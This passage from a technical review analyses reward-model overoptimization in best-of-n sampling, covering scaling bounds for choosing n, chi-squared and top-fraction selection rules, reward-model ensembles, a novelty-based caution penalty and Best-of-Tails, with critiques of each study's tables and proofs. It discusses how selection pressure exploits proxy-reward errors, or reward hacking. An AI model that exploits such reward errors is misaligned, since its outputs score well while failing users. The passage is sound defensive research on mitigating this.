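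In their model, the gold rewards of a large pool of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random part of the pool is suitable as answers, and any given response has probability p of being included. The value of p represents how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. At p = 1, every comparison is relevant to every prompt, while at p = 0.01, a response from the training data has only a 1% chance of being a suitable answer to a new prompt.

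The average gain in gold reward over the reference policy is then at most

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Raising the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by δ requires a KL divergence of at least δ²/(2σ²) nats. A KL divergence of K nats can therefore raise the mean gold reward by at most σ√(2K).

M limits the achievable reward because M comparisons include at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are suitable for a given prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so their expected reward is the mean. At best, a policy can find the top response among those 2pM. If rewards are normal, that response's reward is on average at most σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

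Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K near log(pM), because a much smaller K doesn't make full use of the data and a much larger one adds pressure without further benefit. If pM = 100, this is about 4.6 nats, or about 270 candidates by the usual best-of-n formula. In general, the recommended n is about 2.7pM, so ten times as much data would justify ten times as many candidates.

### How exact is the recommendation?

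The upper bound doesn't show that a gain this large is possible. To find an achievable gain, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking. About p√(2M) of these responses are suitable for a given prompt, so the guaranteed gain stops growing at log(p√(2M)) nats.

They describe the upper and lower bounds as within a factor of √2 of each other. That is accurate when p = 1 or in the limit of very large M, but otherwise the gap can be much larger. With M = 1,000 and p = 0.1, pM is again 100. The upper bound stops growing at 5.3 nats, or about 545 candidates, and the guaranteed gain stops at 1.5 nats, or about 11 candidates. The recommended 270 is between these, but the theory gives no reason to choose it over other values in that range.

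The value of p is also unknown. Aouad and colleagues call it a stylized measure and don't estimate it in their experiments. A tenfold error in p changes the recommended n by a factor of ten.

The theory doesn't predict a fall in quality either. The proxy reward in the proof is a posterior mean, the average gold reward of a response given all the comparison data. For any policy that uses only those data, the expected gold reward then equals the expected proxy reward, so extra pressure leads to a plateau at worst. Aouad and colleagues' warning that a larger K risks overoptimization doesn't follow from their theorems. The falling part of the curve, which Gao and colleagues described with the coefficient β, must come from the ways a trained reward model differs from a posterior mean.

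### What the experiment tests

Aouad and colleagues tested their law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct to generate 600 answers to each of 1,000 user-submitted prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, and used the gold model's preferences to produce up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any n.

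For each proxy size, they fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to these peak rewards, using ten amounts of data. The table shows R², the share of variation that each curve explains, for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies. With noisy labels, about a third of the comparisons had the opposite result.

| f(M) | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
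| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The experiment gives good evidence that the peak reward grows much more slowly than √M as the amount of data increases. The evidence for √log M in particular is weaker, because over this range of M a graph of √log M against log M is almost straight, deviating from a line by only about 4% of its total rise. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxies slightly better than √log M did. With exact labels, √log M fitted the two larger sizes better than log M by a small but statistically significant margin. Results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with exponential reweighting.

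The fitted curves also include a free constant a, which the theory doesn't have. In the theory, the gain depends on p inside the logarithm. A good fit therefore shows that the curve has roughly the right shape, but it doesn't confirm the predicted size of the gain or provide an estimate of p. The gold rewards weren't exactly normally distributed either. On all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the distribution had a longer tail of low rewards than of high ones.

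Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts, so 300,000 comparisons on just a few prompts might not give the same result.

The main limitation of these fits for choosing n is that they describe the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs. The researchers found each peak by checking gold rewards at every n they tested, and someone setting n in advance doesn't have those rewards. The researchers also don't report the n at which each proxy peaked.

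The recommendation predicts that the best n should grow in proportion to M if p stays the same. A proxy trained on 300,000 comparisons should then peak at 500 times as many candidates as one trained on 600, for example at 5,000 instead of 10. Aouad and colleagues' best-of-n curves contain the data to test this, at least for proxies that peak before 8,192 candidates. Until someone tests it, a team that doubles its training data has some reason to try a larger n, but not to double it without checking.

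## Penalizing doubtful scores so that extra samples do less harm

An alternative to tuning n is to change the selection rule so that quality levels off past the peak. The number of candidates can then be as large as the computing budget allows. Some rules limit how far selection can shift the overall distribution of outputs, and others penalize individual answers whose scores look unreliable.

### A penalty on large changes in probability

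InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, makes each output w times as likely as it is under the reference policy, where

w = max(0, (r − k)/β)

and r is the output's proxy reward. The rule never returns an output that scores below the cutoff k. Above the cutoff, the weight rises in a straight line, not exponentially. The user chooses β, and k follows from it because the weights must average 1 over the reference policy's outputs. A larger β lowers the cutoff and makes selection milder.

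The procedure has two steps:

1. Draw and score n candidates, and find the k that makes their average weight 1.
2. Go through n candidates in order, accepting each with probability w divided by the largest possible weight, and return the first one accepted.

If the scores are percentiles and β = 0.005, the cutoff is at the 90th percentile and the largest weight is 20, so the sampler needs about 20 draws on average. The returned outputs average 0.967, the same as for best-of-29, but only 19% of them come from the top 1%, compared with 25% for best-of-29. Drawing 10,000 candidates instead of 100 improves the estimate of k and makes the sampler more likely to accept an output, but it hardly changes which outputs get the most weight.

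These weights maximize the average proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which equals (W − 1)/2, where W is the average weight of the selected outputs. Huang and colleagues penalize W because keeping it small limits the damage from reward errors. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs is ε, its average error on the selected outputs is at most ε√W however the errors are distributed, a guarantee that a small KL divergence doesn't provide. In the example, W is 13.3, so the average error is at most 3.7ε.

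### What "scaling-monotonic" means

Huang and colleagues prove that, once n is large enough relative to 1/β, the expected true reward falls short of a better policy's by at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

where C is the coverage measure from their analysis of best-of-n. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε√C. They also prove that no method based on drawing and scoring candidates can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than this.

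Best-of-n has a weaker guarantee, but the difference matters only for accurate reward models. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound is 0.95 for InferenceTimePessimism and 0.88 for best-of-n at its best n when C = 10 and ε = 0.1. With ε = 0.01, the bounds are 0.09 and 0.19, respectively.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β, the same bound holds for every sufficiently large n. They call their method "scaling-monotonic", but they acknowledge in a footnote that quality can start above the guaranteed level and then fall towards it as n grows. The guaranteed level also depends on β. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the bound's last term alone is 1, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

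The table shows the relative change in accuracy when going from a single answer to 8,192 candidates, for the weakest of the four reward models (OpenAssistant) and the largest (ArmoRM).

| Task and language model | OpenAssistant: best-of-n | OpenAssistant: with penalty | ArmoRM: best-of-n | ArmoRM: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Phi-3-Mini | −6% | +1% | +13% | +12% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | −12% | +4% | +64% | +53% |
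| GSM8K, Llama-3-3B | −4% | +5% | +30% | +30% |
| MATH, Phi-3-Mini | +3% | +3% | +22% | +27% |
| MATH, Mistral-7B | −20% | +10% | +102% | +91% |

The penalty turned most of the losses with the weak reward model into small gains, but it sometimes reduced the gains with the strong one, most clearly for Mistral-7B on GSM8K. The comparison gives the penalty an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but left n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well. They expected this for answers that are simply right or wrong, where their theory already gives best-of-n a near-optimal guarantee. The penalty might help more on open-ended prompts, but their test of these was too small and noisy to show a difference between the methods.

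### The reply from win rates

Adam Block, who helped develop InferenceTimePessimism, later co-wrote a partial defence of best-of-n. He and Sriraman prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal when quality is measured by win rate against an ordinary output from the reference policy. They count a tie as half a win and compare best-of-n only with policies whose outputs the reference policy could also produce.

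The full bound depends on the reward model's pairwise error, e. Up to a constant, the win rate falls short of the better policy's by at most n·e·log(1/e) plus the better policy's "excess mass". The excess mass is the part of the better policy's probability that lies above M times the reference policy's, with M = n/log(1/e). The proof that no other method can guarantee a much smaller shortfall assumes that each individual output has zero probability, which is only approximately true of long answers.

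The result also extends to win rates against another model, such as GPT-4, but the error term is then multiplied by the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities for any output. That ratio could be enormous for long answers from very different models.

The two analyses measure different things, so neither refutes the other. Under win rate, a disastrous answer counts as one loss, just like an answer that is slightly worse than usual. That suits a chatbot competing for users' preferences. If rare disasters are much more harmful than ordinary disappointments, expected reward is the better measure, and the earlier criticism of best-of-n still applies.

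Best-of-n can still overoptimize under win rate when n is too large. To address this, Sriraman and Block draw n candidates, keep the top n/M by score (rounded up), and return one of these at random. With n = 1,000 and M = 10, the method returns a random candidate from the top 100. This is the quantilizer described earlier, with the threshold set by rank. The bound becomes M·e plus the excess mass plus 1/n, so extra candidates no longer increase the error term.

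Here too, quality may not improve steadily with n, even though the bound does. With M = 4 and a perfect reward model, the mean percentile is 0.80 for 4 candidates but 0.75 for 5, because rounding up adds a second candidate to the random choice. It is 0.83 for 8 candidates and approaches 0.875 as n grows. Using only multiples of M for n avoids these drops.

Sriraman and Block also construct cases where the chi-squared penalty has a far worse win rate than their rule, even with the best β. They report no experiments, and they expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method when falling quality at large n isn't a concern.

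### Disagreement between reward models

The chi-squared and top-fraction rules limit the influence of all high scores, including correct ones. A more selective approach lowers only the scores that seem unreliable. One sign of unreliability is disagreement among several reward models.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using an experiment modelled on Gao and colleagues'. A 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. The researchers trained five proxy reward models with 44 million parameters each and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

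Suppose four of the five models give a bad answer a score of 1, and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6. Its mean score is 2, so it beats a good answer that all five models score at 1.8. But its minimum score is 1, and its mean minus half the variance is 0, so the good answer wins under both of those rules.

With up to 12,500 candidates, or about 8.4 nats, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization when they used the ensemble's minimum score or the variance penalty. Using the mean score did lead to overoptimization when they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate annotator disagreement. At the largest n, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the single models' average with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Ensembles also helped when the proxies were larger or had more training data.

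Ensembles can still fail when all the members make the same error. If all five models give the bad answer a 6, the variance is zero and every rule selects it. Coste and colleagues' proxies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, differing only in the random initialization of the output layer and the order of the data. Such an ensemble can detect errors caused by chance in training, but not biases in the comparisons, such as annotators' preference for lists. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles don't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members share some errors.

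Wang and colleagues use trusted scores to decide how heavily to weight each of the four language models in the pool described earlier. When Qwen2-1.5B generated the candidates, the tuned weights were 35 for the strongest model, 1.9 for another, and negative for the remaining two. Using trusted scores this way can correct a shared error only if at least one model doesn't make it. Wang and colleagues leave the effect of correlation between the models to future work.

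Ensembles also require extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to avoid this by using an uncertainty estimate that works with a single, already trained reward model.

### Caution: a penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues provide such an estimate, which they call caution. It adapts a technique from reinforcement learning in which a program seeks out situations that a small network predicts badly, since these are probably new. Caution instead avoids answers that the network predicts badly, because the reward model's scores for them may be unreliable.

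A second network learns to predict the internal features that a frozen reward model produces after its tenth layer. It was trained on up to 5,000 ordinary answers that the language model had written to GSM8K training problems, with no information about which were correct. For a new answer, the penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and actual features. The penalty takes about as much computation as the reward model's score.

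The table shows percentage accuracy at the best n and at n = 512, using the same language model and main reward model as the GSM8K experiment at the start. MATH-500 is a set of competition maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Selection by | GSM8K: best n | GSM8K: n = 512 | MATH-500: best n | MATH-500: n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: best n | BIG-Bench Hard: n = 512 |
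|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The caution penalty greatly reduced the drops in accuracy, but when the reward was part of the score, accuracy still fell by 1.5 points on GSM8K and 7.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the model being unreliable there. The penalty still worked on BIG-Bench Hard, even though its network had been trained only on grade-school maths.

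Answer format may explain part of this success. Yu and colleagues note that many answers contained the right number but not in the required format, and that the penalty filtered them out. In one of their examples, a long, wrong answer lacked the required final line. The reward model ranked it near the top, and the penalty moved it near the bottom. A simple format check might have produced some of the same gain. The penalty favors familiar answers, which could be a drawback in open-ended writing, where an unusual answer may be the best one.

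Accuracy also depends on which features the second network learns to predict. When Yu and colleagues trained it to predict a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger second networks matched the reward model's features more closely but gave slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

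Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified model, but that model doesn't include overoptimization. The reward's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, so best-of-n keeps improving as n grows. If quality and error have equal variance, best-of-n achieves 71% of the best possible gain at every n, while caution approaches 100%. The evidence that caution keeps quality from falling as n grows comes from the experiments.

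### Adapting the penalty to each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use the shape of a prompt's scores to decide how cautious to be. After scaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1, they give a candidate with score r the weight

(1 + (α − 1)r/λ)^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, this weight becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-n, with λ as the temperature. At α = 2, it increases linearly with the score. Under the exponential weight with λ = 0.1, a candidate that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.5. With the same λ, it is 2.9 times as likely at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times as likely at α = 2.

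To set α, the method measures how far each of the top √n candidates is from the maximum score of 1. It compares these gaps with the gap of the next candidate down and averages the logarithms of the ratios. The result, κ, is large when the best candidates are very close to the maximum. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, but it isn't the same as the rare, enormous errors described earlier. The method then sets

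α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is usually the median κ over all prompts. Half of the prompts therefore get an α of at least 1.5, even if the reward model is perfect.

The theory behind this choice is weak. Hsu and colleagues argue that a large κ calls for the straight-line weight, because errors do too much damage under the exponential one. But their approximation greatly overstates the extra damage, giving 0.25ε for κ = 100 and λ = 0.1 when direct calculation gives 0.011ε. With the exact value, the exponential weight does better on their own measure unless ε is above about 0.5, and even a reward model that gave every answer a score of 0.5 would have an error no larger than that.

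The experiments are more encouraging. The tests on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) used three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy with best-of-n and soft best-of-n often peaked and then fell. The straight-line rule levelled off early, while Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher accuracy and kept it. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm.

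The straight-line weight as written leaves out Huang and colleagues' cutoff. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this weight can't favor high scores more strongly than best-of-2 does, whatever λ is. This may be why it levelled off so early, and InferenceTimePessimism with a well-chosen β could be a stronger competitor.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that κ is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and misleading when the scores form several clusters.

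### The penalty weight is a new setting

All of these rules except the ensemble minimum require choosing another number in place of n. The table shows results for the earlier example, where true reward equals the proxy percentile up to 0.95 and is zero above it. Each row allows the same maximum increase in an output's probability. The last two columns assume unlimited candidates.

| Maximum increase | Best-of-n | Chi-squared penalty | Random choice from the top fraction |
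|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 4 times | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 10 times | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 20 times | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 40 times | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The two alternatives reach a slightly higher peak in true reward than best-of-n, but true reward falls faster past the peak. Their advantage is that adding candidates does no harm once the setting is right. As with n, the proxy rewards alone aren't enough to determine the right setting.

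Yu and colleagues tested a range of penalty weights on GSM8K, and their results show the trade-off in practice. A weight of 0 uses only the reward, and a weight of 1 uses only the penalty.

| Penalty weight | Accuracy at the best n | Accuracy at n = 512 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.2 | 79.5 | 72.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.6 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 1.1 |
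| 1 | 81.3 | 79.8 | 1.5 |

At weights of 0.6 and above, a badly chosen n lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, compared with almost 8 without a penalty. Accuracy at n = 512 changed little between weights of 0.6 and 1, but at a weight of 0.2 it was 8.5 points below its maximum. Too weak a penalty was therefore about as harmful as too large an n, while too strong a penalty did little harm. The best weight gained only about 3 points over plain best-of-n at its own best n.

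The best weight also varies between tasks and reward models. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy at n = 512 was 22.1% with the penalty alone and 11.0% with the reward added. With a good reward model, a strong penalty is more likely to discard useful information, as happened with ArmoRM and Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues found that a range of β values reduced overoptimization, but avoiding it entirely usually required tuning. Coste and colleagues report that many reasonable variance penalties worked in their experiment.

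The penalty's weight can be tuned on a small set of trusted scores, just as n can. It makes sense to compare several weights at the largest n the system will use, along with plain best-of-n at a few smaller values. Plain best-of-n at a smaller n uses less compute, so it is preferable if it does just as well.
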